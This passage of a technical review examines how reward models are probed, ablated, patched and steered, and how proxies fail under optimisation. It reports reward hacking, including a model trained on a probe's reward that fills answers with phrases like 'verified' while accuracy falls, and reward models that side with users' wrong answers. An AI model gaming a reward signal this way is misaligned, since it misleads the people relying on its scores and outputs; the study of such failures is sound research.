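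Scores that distinguish two generators may not distinguish good reasoning from bad. The same study included a more useful test, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions selected from 59,000. The fine-tuned model solved 77.0% of MATH500 when the solutions were selected by the reward model's scores for the full text, including the chain of thought, and 77.8% when they were selected by its scores for the final response alone, a difference of four problems out of 500. Random selection gave only 68.4%, so scores that covered the chain of thought still contained a lot of useful information.

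Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, used the same 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose among complete solutions by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The reward model did about as well as majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model. With 64 solutions per problem, the two methods had identical accuracy in all six combinations of model and test. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reward model offers little or no benefit. But in every combination, its choices were 5 to 13 points more accurate than a single solution. The scores were therefore probably still related to correctness, although the tests are small and the individual gains are uncertain.

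The weaker results of Dontsov and colleagues may come partly from their step-by-step method. A reasoning model often notices and corrects its own mistakes, so choosing a slightly better next step may not improve the final answer. The length of the reasoning may also contribute. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues, with a theoretical analysis and some experimental support, that process reward models make larger errors on longer chains of thought.

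The evidence on whether formatting affects scores is mixed. *Reward Under Attack* reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes the score from leading process reward models, which counts against a strong dependence on surface details. However, the same models often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning and rewarded text that merely sounded careful. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that cutting off part of the question changed scores less than altering its numbers did, and that leaving out reasoning steps changed them a lot. It concludes that reward models respond mainly to whether a solution is complete and consistent. If so, a branching chain of thought could get unreliable scores even if it were formatted exactly like a standard solution.

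### Controls that would decide

The most direct test is to rewrite the whitespace, punctuation and special characters of reasoning traces to match standard solutions, without changing the words or the division into steps, and then score the traces again. If the five candidates still rank in the same order, formatting is not causing the reward model's errors. If the order changes and guidance starts to help, Dontsov and colleagues' explanation is probably right.

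The probes still need to be compared with a regression that predicts the score from step length and position alone, with all the steps of a problem on the same side of the split. If this regression also reaches an R squared of about 0.6 on reasoning traces, step length and position are enough to explain the result at layer 2. For the autoencoder, one could compare how the ranking of candidates changes after ablating the 40 formatting units with how it changes after ablating 40 other equally active units. Labels for whether individual steps are correct would show whether the reward model ranks steps worse in reasoning traces or whether better ranking just matters less there.

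### Testing a probe on another generator

A researcher can check in advance whether a probe transfers. In the running example, one would have a second language model, B, write 16 responses to each of the same 500 prompts that the first model, A, answered. Using the same prompts ensures that a difference in topics can't explain the result. The researcher then fits one probe to each model's responses to the 400 fitting prompts and tests both probes on both models' responses to the other 100. The within-prompt correlations might be:

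| Probe fitted on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's responses | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| B's responses | 0.45 | 0.74 |

Here the score is about equally decodable for both models, but the probes don't transfer between them. If the probe fitted on B had also reached only 0.41 on B's responses, the next step would be to compare the standard deviations of the scores. If the within-prompt standard deviation of B's scores were 0.4 times that of A's, the range formula would lower the correlation from 0.75 to 0.41, and the narrower range would be enough to explain the drop.

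Comparing the directions of the two probes can help, but fitted weights are unstable, so a low cosine alone is weak evidence of a change. The researcher should standardise both sets of hidden states with the same means and standard deviations, and also fit two probes to separate halves of A's prompts as a baseline. If those two probes have a cosine of 0.6, a cosine of 0.55 between A's probe and B's is little evidence of a change. Running both probes on the same responses and correlating their predictions is often more informative, because probes with quite different weights can make nearly the same predictions.

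Pooling the two models' responses can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose B's responses average two standard deviations higher than A's on both a feature and the score, but the feature and score are unrelated within each model's responses. The correlation over all the responses is then 0.5, only because the feature indicates which model wrote each response. Units like the 50 that Dontsov and colleagues selected would be especially prone to this. Subtracting each model's own averages for each prompt removes the problem.

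None of these checks uses a measure of quality, so they can't detect a score that no longer tracks it. To detect that, the researcher needs correctness labels or human comparisons for some of B's responses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to keep monitoring during training, because the language model's responses gradually become less like the reward model's training data. It recommends tracking the distribution of scores and looking for responses with unusually high scores but little independent support.

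## Does the reward model use the features that correlate with its score?

A probe could predict the score on new prompts, at matched lengths and for responses from several language models, and still rely on a feature that the reward model does not use. At the reward head, w shows whether a feature affects the score, but no such vector connects layer 24 of 36 directly to the score. A researcher has to change the feature at that layer and see whether the score changes.

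### Present or used

Hidden states contain much more information than a reward model needs, partly because the original language model learned to track anything that helps predict the next token. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) distinguishes analyses of a model's structure from analyses of its decisions. A probe for the score gives evidence about structure, by showing that the hidden states contain information about the score that a linear map can extract.

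A model can encode a property in its hidden states without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2021) showed that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encoded linguistic properties that the task didn't require. In synthetic tasks, models even encoded properties that varied at random. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel et al., 2021) proposed removing a property from the hidden states and measuring how the model's output changes. In BERT, an early language model, the accuracy of a probe for a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property changed the output.

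A reward model uses a feature if changing that feature, with everything else at that layer fixed, changes the score. The common tests are ablation, adding a direction, and activation patching.

### Ablation

To ablate a feature at layer 24, the researcher first runs the reward model on a response and records the score. The researcher then runs the model on the same response again, but replaces the feature's value after layer 24 with a neutral one before the remaining 12 layers process the hidden state. A large change in the score shows that the later layers depend on something the ablation altered.

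When a test replaces a coordinate with a neutral value, the choice of value affects what the result shows. Suppose a coordinate averages 40 across responses, with a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to zero moves it 40 standard deviations from its average, to a value the later layers never received in training, so a drop in the score may only show that the model malfunctions on such values. Setting it to 40 removes the differences between responses but keeps the coordinate at its normal level.

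An ablation can also leave the score unchanged even though the model uses the ablated information, because the model can use a second copy instead. That copy may lie along another direction, like the second unit for repeated text that Riggs and Brinkmann found, or at other tokens, where later attention layers can read it.

The opposite error is to remove too much. In the earlier example with w = (1, 0), the score depends on citations, technical vocabulary has a weight of zero, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose a researcher looks for a vocabulary direction by subtracting the average hidden state of plain responses from that of technical ones. Because the technical responses also cite more, the result will be close to (0.9, 1), or (0.67, 0.74) when scaled to length 1. Removing this direction from a response with h = (1, 1) lowers its score from 1 to 0.06. The ablation seems to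 show that nearly the whole score depends on vocabulary, even though vocabulary has no effect on it.

### Adding a direction

A researcher can add more of a feature instead of removing it. They pick a direction v of length 1, replace the hidden state h with h + αv for several values of α, and plot the score against α. The slope is the number of points the score gains per unit of v. When researchers add a direction like this to change a language model's behaviour, they call it steering.

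A steep slope shows that the score is sensitive to v at that layer. As with the weights in w, v may still explain little of the difference in score between real responses if the feature varies little among them. Large values of α can push the hidden state outside its normal range, and a direction built from contrasting examples again includes whatever else differed between them.

### Activation patching

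Patching takes its replacement values from a real response, and preference data supplies suitable pairs. The procedure is:

1. Run the reward model on the rejected response and save the output of every attention block and MLP.
2. Run it on the preferred response and record the score.
3. Run it on the preferred response again, but replace the output of one component with the saved one, and let the later layers respond.
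4. Record the change in score, then repeat for the next component.

Nadaf calls this direction noising and uses it to test whether a component is necessary for the high score. Denoising puts a component's output from the preferred response into the run on the rejected one, to test whether that component alone is sufficient to raise the score.

The two can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both detect correctness, both are active on the preferred response, and neither is active on the rejected one. The detection is worth three points:

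| How the score uses A and B | Change from noising A | Change from denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | +3 |
| Both are needed | −3 | 0 |

Noising alone would miss A in the first case because B still supplies the information. Running both catches either case.

A researcher can test a single feature, rather than a whole component, by replacing only the projection on v in the preferred response's hidden state with the rejected response's value. That value is realistic by itself, but it may never occur with the rest of that hidden state.

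### Contribution against patching effect

The score is a sum of direct contributions from the attention blocks and MLPs, so it is tempting to treat the components with the largest contributions as the important ones. Nadaf tested this on the Skywork model and ArmoRM. For the first pair in each of three categories, he ranked 64 components by the size of their contribution along w and by the size of their noising effect, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

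| Category | Skywork | p-value | ArmoRM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

Each figure comes from one pair of responses. The p-values are based on the number of components, so they don't measure how much the correlation would vary from pair to pair. Nadaf acknowledges this but considers the overall result consistent enough to report. The sample is probably small because patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the contributions. At that rate, patching 30 pairs in each of the three categories would take 45 hours per model.

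Components' contributions can have a low or negative correlation with their patching effects even in a completely linear model with no redundancy. A contribution measures only a component's direct effect on the final sum, whereas patching an early component also changes everything that later components compute from its output. For example, an early component might contribute 0.1 points directly, while five later ones each read its output and contribute 2 points. Patching the early component removes all six contributions, or 10.1 points, while patching any of the later ones removes 2. The component with the smallest contribution then has the largest patching effect, and the rank correlation is −1.

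Nadaf attributes the result partly to redundancy, suggesting that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP changes. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points) but patching effects near zero. However, parallel paths can't compensate for a change to the last MLP, because only the final rescaling and the reward head come after it. Replacing its output at the last token of the preferred response with its output at the last token of the rejected one should change the score by about the difference between its two contributions.

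A more likely explanation is that the software copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own activations. Since the score depends only on the last token and an MLP treats each token separately, patching the last MLP then has no effect, however much that MLP contributes to the score. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token gets an activation from the middle of the other response. Either way, the patch doesn't change the quantity that the contribution measures.

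The large patching effects are doubtful too. On the same pair, patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, and patching the second changed it by 11.53. Across 200 helpfulness pairs, the average gap between the two responses was 6.4 points. If this pair was at all typical, patching the first MLP moved the score several times as far as replacing the entire response would have. The first MLP mostly processes individual words, and patching copies its outputs by position, so the word "energy" in one response gets the output for whatever word is at the same position in the other. The resulting hidden state matches neither response, and the 30-point change may measure how badly this disrupts the model.

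The software includes a check for such cases, but Nadaf reports the comparison only for the ordinary patcher. The check measures the Mahalanobis distance between a patched activation and normal ones, which is the distance in standard deviations after allowing for correlations between coordinates. It flags anything above 2. For normally distributed vectors of 4,096 numbers, the typical distance is √4,096, or 64. Unless the software rescales the distance, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every activation, including unpatched ones.

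Nadaf advises researchers to use contributions for exploration and to confirm important claims by patching. The advice is sound because the two methods measure different things. It is still unclear how strongly their results disagree in real reward models. Finding out would take many pairs of texts that differ in only a word or two, such as "2+2 equals 4" and "2+2 equals 5", an example from the software's introduction. The tokens in such a pair line up, so each patch replaces a word's activation with that of its counterpart.

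### Directions for confidence, hedging and other concepts

Nadaf also tested directions for six concepts. For each one, he took pairs of texts that did and did not show the concept, averaged the differences between their hidden states, and scaled the result to length 1. He then computed the cosine between this direction and w, and the slope of the score when he added the direction to the last token's hidden state, with α between −2 and 2. The last column divides the slope by the cosine. The results for the Skywork model are:

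| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Nadaf presents the slopes as causal evidence, and the straight dose-response lines as a strong sign that the model represents the concepts as linear directions. Whether the results support these claims depends on where he added the directions. If he added them after the last layer, the new score is w·(h + αv) + b, so the slope is w·v, which is the length of w times the cosine between w and v. Any direction, even a random one, would then produce a straight line, and the slope would contain no information beyond the cosine.

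The software works at the final layer by default, and the paper doesn't mention another layer for these results. The nearly constant ratio in the last column is also consistent with the final layer, where the final rescaling would explain the small variation. Adding the directions at layer 16 would be a real test, because the 16 layers after it could amplify, remove or reverse their effect.

On ArmoRM, the ratio of slope to cosine ranges from about 0.05 to 0.10. The cosine uses the average of the 19 objective directions, while the score combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The slopes therefore add some information beyond the cosines, mainly about how poorly the average direction represents the score.

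The signs are also odd, because confidence and hedging should be roughly opposite, yet both have a positive cosine with w (0.261 and 0.245). Each direction is the average of the two plus or minus half their difference. The average contributes (0.261 + 0.245)/2 = 0.253 to the cosine, and the half-difference only 0.008, so nearly all the alignment comes from what the two directions share rather than from the contrast between sounding sure and sounding unsure. The alignment is unlikely to be due to chance, since random directions with 4,096 coordinates have cosines of around 0.016 in size. Perhaps the texts that showed a concept were also longer or better written than the texts that didn't, whatever the concept.

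Tests on whole texts also suggest that the labels are unreliable. Adding the confidence and verbosity directions raised the Skywork model's score, but when Nadaf compared texts that differed in tone or length, the model scored the more confident and the longer versions lower on average. These comparisons used only two or three pairs of texts for each trait, so they are weak evidence too.

Fein and colleagues built a cleaner hedging direction from answers that were identical except for an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the phrase to correct answers made five reward models less likely to score them above wrong ones, by 22.6 percentage points on average. After they removed the hedging direction by null-space projection, the penalty was within 4 points of zero for all five. Hedging therefore lowered the score because w had a component pointing against this direction. The Skywork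 models in this study are newer than the one Nadaf used, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but Fein and colleagues' result is much easier to interpret because they used matched text.

### Coordinates that predict success

Ablation has produced larger effects in language models that write answers than in reward models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a problem. The probes were small two-layer neural networks rather than linear maps. Training encouraged their predictions to stay consistent from one token to the next and to match the final result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

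Xu and colleagues then applied the probes to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On average across four models and two benchmarks, a probe had a 67% chance of ranking a problem that the model went on to solve above one that it failed. Ranking problems by length alone reached 62%, and beat the probe on both benchmarks for one model, so part of what the probes detect may be simple. Keeping only the coordinates with the largest weights, less than 1% of the total, hardly reduced the probe's accuracy.

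To test whether the model depends on these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics and measured its accuracy on MATH500. They tested four layers this way, one at a time. As controls, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen in other ways. The unmodified model's accuracy was 75.2%.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Mean |
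|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% for predicting success | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Random | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Top 1% for predicting the next token | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Largest MLP weights | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 65.8 |

The model clearly depends on the coordinates the probe selected, but zeroing them doesn't show whether it depends on them because they predict success. Zeroing a coordinate removes everything it encodes, which is usually more than one feature.

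Xu and colleagues warn that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have very large activations, and that probes trained on different samples may not select the same ones. The possible overlap is a serious problem because setting a coordinate to zero when its value is normally in the thousands changes the hidden state drastically, and the model could fail whatever the coordinate represents. The selection could easily favour such coordinates, because gradient descent makes larger updates to the weights on larger inputs unless the researcher standardises them first. Wanda, which takes activation size into account, was the most damaging control, reducing accuracy to 48.2% in layer 3. Replacing the coordinates with their averages instead of zero, or adding a control group with equally large activations, would help to show whether the damage comes from what the coordinates represent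 or from the size of their activations.

In a further experiment, zeroing the selected coordinates in layer 2 lowered accuracy by 16 to 40 points on three reasoning benchmarks but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. This is some evidence against general damage, but reasoning problems usually need long answers, and small errors have more chances to accumulate over several hundred tokens than in a one-word answer. Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary, which seems right.

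The experiment would be worth repeating on a reward model, but with the ranking of responses as the measure of success. In the running example, one would replace 41 of the 4,096 coordinates at layer 24 and check whether the 16 responses to each prompt still ranked in the same order. An equal drop in all 16 scores would not affect which response is chosen.

### Agreement with the user

A reward model may use a feature, such as agreement with the user, that is useful on some prompts and harmful on others. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models questions in which the user suggested an answer, and compared the score for that answer with the scores for others. On questions where a model ranked the correct answer highest without a suggestion, the models switched to a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when the user suggested it.

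To remove this tendency, Fein and colleagues computed a direction from responses that agreed with the user's suggestion and responses that gave another answer, then projected it out of the last hidden state. In the table, "caving" means switching from the right answer to the user's wrong one, and "accepting help" means switching from a wrong answer to the user's right one. The figures are percentages on BigBench, a collection of varied multiple-choice tasks, before and after projection:

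| Reward model | Caving | Accepting help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 68.7 → 64.6 | 41.2 → 34.2 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.5 → 17.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 54.5 → 30.2 | 65.9 → 26.2 |

Caving fell by 13 percentage points on average, but accepting help fell by 33. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the AllenAI model's rate of caving fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, but its rate of accepting help on questions it had got wrong fell from 82.6% to 37.2%.

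Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals inside the reward model. As further evidence, they report that a linear classifier was poor at distinguishing agreement with a correct user from agreement with an incorrect one. It ranked a random example of one above a random example of the other only 49% to 77% of the time, well below the results for verbose and concise answers.

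Some of the loss would occur even if a direction encoded only agreement. Suppose a reward model scores its own answer 1 point above the user's, then adds 2 points to the user's answer for agreement. The user's answer now ranks first, and removing the bonus reverses the ranking. This happens whether the user is right or wrong, so removing the bonus must make the model adopt the user's answer less often in both cases.

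This doesn't explain every result. On multiple-choice versions of school maths problems, the AllenAI model caved more often after the projection (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted help much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). Removing a pure agreement bonus couldn't increase caving, so the direction must have included something else that the model used, possibly information about which answer was correct.

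A reward model's scores for competing answers are probably closer together on questions where it ranks them wrongly. If so, a smaller agreement bonus could still correct many of its mistakes while reversing fewer of its correct rankings. Fein and colleagues removed the agreement direction completely, and varied the strength of the projection only in a separate experiment on stated confidence. In that experiment, removing half of the component worked better than removing all of it for two of the five models.

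## Does a feature that tracks the score also track quality?

Even if a reward model uses a feature, the feature may have little to do with quality. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and two quantities that both correlate with the score may correlate weakly or not at all with each other. If a feature correlates at 0.9 with the score and the score correlates at 0.6 with quality, the feature's correlation with quality could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.89.

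A correlation of 0.6 between score and quality is realistic for a useful reward model. If both are normally distributed, the score ranks about 70% of random pairs correctly, which is close to the share of labelers' choices that OpenAI's reward models predicted.

### From two correlations to a third

To derive the range, standardise the feature f, the score r and the quality q, and split f and q into a part that the score predicts and a remainder:

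f = 0.9r + e and q = 0.6r + u

The remainders e and u are uncorrelated with r and have variances of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The correlation between f and q is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + Cov(e, u). A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, here √0.19 × √0.64 = 0.35, so the correlation lies between 0.54 − 0.35 and 0.54 + 0.35. For any two correlations a and b, the limits are

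ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a feature correlates positively with the reward score, and the score correlates positively with quality, the feature must correlate positively with quality only if the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. Suppose the score's correlation with quality is 0.6. A feature that correlates at 0.9 with the score must then correlate positively with quality, but if it correlated at 0.7 with the score, its correlation with quality could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99.

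A feature that correlates strongly with the score can track quality closely or only weakly. Suppose the score is r = 0.6q + 0.8t, where q is quality, t is a confident tone uncorrelated with quality, and both have unit variance. The features 0.89q + 0.46t and 0.19q + 0.98t both correlate with the score at about 0.9, but the first mostly measures quality and the second mostly measures tone.

Researchers can't distinguish these cases using hidden states and scores alone, because Cov(e, u) depends on quality. They also need separate quality labels, such as human ratings or checked answers, for some of the same responses. Rating all 16 responses to 20 prompts would give a within-prompt correlation with a standard error of about 0.06, which is much more informative than a range from 0.19 to 0.89. Noisy ratings pull the measured correlation towards zero, so it helps to have several people rate each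 response.

The bound also assumes that all three correlations are computed on the same responses, and that they are either all pooled across prompts or all within-prompt. A feature's correlation with the score on one set of prompts therefore can't be combined with the reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark.

### Probing for named qualities

Researchers can also probe the hidden states for quality without using the score. Huo and colleagues did this in the study of six properties described earlier, and released their tasks as a benchmark called MRMBench. The harmlessness labels come from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for the other five properties come from HelpSteer's ratings. Each task has an easy version with two classes and a hard version with three.

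The table shows percentage accuracy on the easy version. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average in the main results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a baseline, and it is unclear how much reward training it had.

| Quality | RM-Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.1 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.4 | 72.6 |
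| Coherence | 72.5 | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Average | 74.4 | 75.2 | 79.6 |

The classifiers for RM-Gemma-2B, the smaller model, probably gave every response the same label. The "helpful" class covers the same ratings in both versions of the benchmark, and accuracy on helpfulness is 71.7% in both. Accuracy on harmlessness is 54.5% in the easy version and 45.5% in the hard one. These add up to 100%, as they would if the classifier called everything harmful in one version and harmless in the other.

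If so, the first column shows what a probe can score without using the hidden state, and GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B clearly beats that score only on harmlessness. The hidden states may still contain information about the other five qualities, because each classifier had a single pass through the data, or only about 100 updates, and some may not have had enough training. Reporting AUROC, on which a constant answer scores no better than chance, would help settle whether they do.

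Huo and colleagues also tested whether MRMBench predicts how useful a reward model is for training. They built ten reward models from two language models and five amounts of preference data (50,000 to 400,000 pairs), then used each to train the same chatbot with reinforcement learning. For every quality, accuracy on the hard version of the benchmark correlated at more than 0.8 with how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's responses to the original chatbot's. The correlation with an overall win rate was 0.89 for MRMBench, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, both of which test how well reward models rank pairs of responses.

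Ten models are too few to establish that MRMBench predicts better than RM-Bench. The usual 95% confidence intervals for their correlations would overlap heavily, at about 0.59 to 0.97 for MRMBench and 0.30 to 0.95 for RM-Bench. The ten models also differ only in size and amount of data, and more data probably improves both the probes and the chatbot. Reward models with different training recipes would provide a harder test.

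The study's other method, inference-time probing, is meant to show which qualities a particular score relies on. For each quality, Huo and colleagues group labeled responses into clusters and average the hidden states in each cluster. They measure the distance from a new response's hidden state to these averages, and take a short distance to mean that the score relies on that quality. The inference is weak because the distance doesn't involve w. A response about bombs may lie close to the harmlessness clusters because of its topic, even if its score doesn't depend on harmlessness.

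The distances seem more useful for detecting unusual responses. During reinforcement learning, Huo and colleagues discarded any response too far from every cluster. The trained chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons with the original, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from one training run per method, but the filter also beat ordinary training at all five distance thresholds they tried.

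### Using a probe to choose among samples

A probe trained on quality labels can replace the reward model in best-of-n sampling. Guo and colleagues, whose linear scorer came up earlier, call theirs SWIFT. For each token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and computes two linear functions of it: a reward r_t and a second value that a sigmoid turns into a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score for the whole response is the weighted average

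R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

For Llama-3.1-8B, this takes about 270,000 parameters, compared with 7.5 billion for the Skywork reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over three language models and over 4, 16 and 64 samples per problem:

| Test set | SWIFT | Best public reward model | Eurus-7B, fine-tuned on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
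| GSM8K | 89.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Code comprehension | 71.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because there Eurus-7B is also trained on each task. SWIFT leads by 0.6 to 8 points in that column. Developers have to train a new scorer for every language model, but this takes little compute.

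Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample amplifies whatever relation the score has with quality, positive or negative. On AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B's single answers were correct 56.6% of the time. When the original Eurus-7B chose among 4, 16 and 64 sampled answers, accuracy fell to 48.4%, 34.6% and 27.2% respectively. Because accuracy fell with only four samples, Eurus-7B must already have tended to score wrong answers higher among ordinary responses. Checking its scores against a small set of correctness labels would have shown this in advance.

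### Using a probe as the training reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used the same probe both to choose among samples and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The work was a student project for a Stanford course and used small models and one arithmetic task, so its results are suggestive at best.

In the Countdown task, the model is given three or four numbers and must write an equation that uses each once to reach a target. A program checks the answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the program's results, then fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning. The regression distinguished correct from incorrect answers on 406 new problems with an AUROC of 0.982. Using it to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

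Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state had no clear effect. Across three strengths, accuracy was between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than with a random direction. The test used only 97 problems, so it could have missed an effect of 10 points. A null result is also to be expected, because the model has done most of the arithmetic by the end of its reasoning.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then continued training the same model, with the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the only reward:

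| Training step | Probe's estimate | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 |

For the first 20 steps, nothing seemed wrong. By the end, the probe scored nearly every answer as correct, but the share of answers the program marked correct had fallen by 25 percentage points. A second run started from a model that had not yet trained on the program's verdicts. It went wrong almost immediately, and the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

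The responses from the second run show that the probe had learned to reward stock phrases. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds, including "step by step" and "verified". In the model that supplied the probe's training data, the count correlated at 0.32 with correctness. At least three kinds appeared in 15% of that model's responses, but in every response after training on the probe. One typical response opens with a line about analysing the problem step by step, then gives (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, when the target is 25.

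The count's correlation with correctness also fell to 0.03, but the fall in accuracy is better evidence because the narrower range of counts may explain some of the drop in correlation.

Yeung and Ramaswamy claim that training on the probe also made its direction causal. After this training, adding the direction at one strength gave 25.3% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for a random direction. But accuracy was 23.7% with no direction added, so most of the gap came from the random direction lowering accuracy. The gap is also only about 1.4 standard errors.

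They conclude that a probe is safer the less the training signal depends on it. In one variant that worked, they multiplied the probe's estimate by the program's verdict. In another, they used the probe only to select which answers to train on. Accuracy was 1.5 to 2.8 points higher than with the program's verdict alone, but the difference was not significant in their stricter analysis. Both variants kept the program's verdict in the reward, so their success may show only that training works when the reward includes a reliable measure of correctness.

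### Why optimisation breaks the correlation

The probe was fitted to responses in which tidy reasoning and correct answers tended to occur together. Few of these responses were tidy but wrong, so the data provided little basis for distinguishing tidiness from correctness. Training then made tidy but wrong responses common, because they were an easy way to get a high reward.

A correlation can be accurate and still fail in this way. Suppose a feature and quality are normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.6. One response in 100,000 is an exception, with a feature value of 6 and a quality of −5. A sample of 8,000 responses has a 92% chance of containing no exceptions, and they change the correlation across all responses by less than 0.001. Best-of-16 sampling would encounter one about every 6,250 prompts.

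Reinforcement learning can make them common. With the usual drift penalty, of strength β, the optimal language model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(f/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty means stronger optimisation:

| β | Share of exceptional responses | Average feature | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.24% | 1.01 | 0.59 |
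| 0.5 | 18% | 2.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 59% | 4.56 | −2.33 |

When responses are optimised for the feature, quality improves at first, as the correlation of 0.6 would suggest, then collapses while the feature value keeps rising. The original sample can't show where the collapse will start, because that depends on responses it almost certainly doesn't contain. Using responses from a different source can also weaken a correlation, but optimisation specifically favours responses with a high feature value, including low-quality ones.

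### What a known correlation guarantees

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, which here is the original language model. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the starting policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. High average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when the cars drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed made the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them never got onto the motorway.

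Their main theorem limits how much damage optimisation can do. For a language model, it follows from the same step as the bound on the third correlation. Standardise the proxy s and quality q on the original model's responses, and write s = ρq + e, where e has a variance of 1 − ρ². Let L be a response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. Over the original model's responses, L has a mean of 1, and its variance is known as the χ² divergence. The new model's average of s is the covariance of L and s over the original responses, and the same holds for q, so

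gain in s = ρ × (gain in q) + Cov(L, e)

The last term can't exceed √((1 − ρ²)χ²), which gives

gain in q ≥ (gain in s − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

In the table above, ρ is 0.6. With β = 2, χ² is about 0.29, and the theorem guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.12 standard deviations; it actually rises by 0.30. With β = 1, χ² is about 2.3 and the guaranteed minimum is −0.34, but quality rises by 0.59. With β = 0.5, the minimum is about −72, which is too low to be useful.

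If the new model is identical to the original, the right-hand side is zero. A model that maximises the right-hand side therefore can't be worse than the original, so this form of training provably avoids reward hacking. The training may not improve the model, though, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that improvement is hard to guarantee in general. The guarantee against reward hacking requires the correct value of ρ, which a developer can't estimate without quality labels.

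For real chatbots, the guarantee is probably too weak to use directly. If training makes each token of a 300-token response just 5% more likely, the whole response becomes more than two million times as likely, and χ² can be enormous. The theorem is more useful as an argument for penalising χ² instead of the usual Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL depends on the logarithm of L, so it penalises a huge increase in a rare response's probability less heavily than χ², which depends on L itself.

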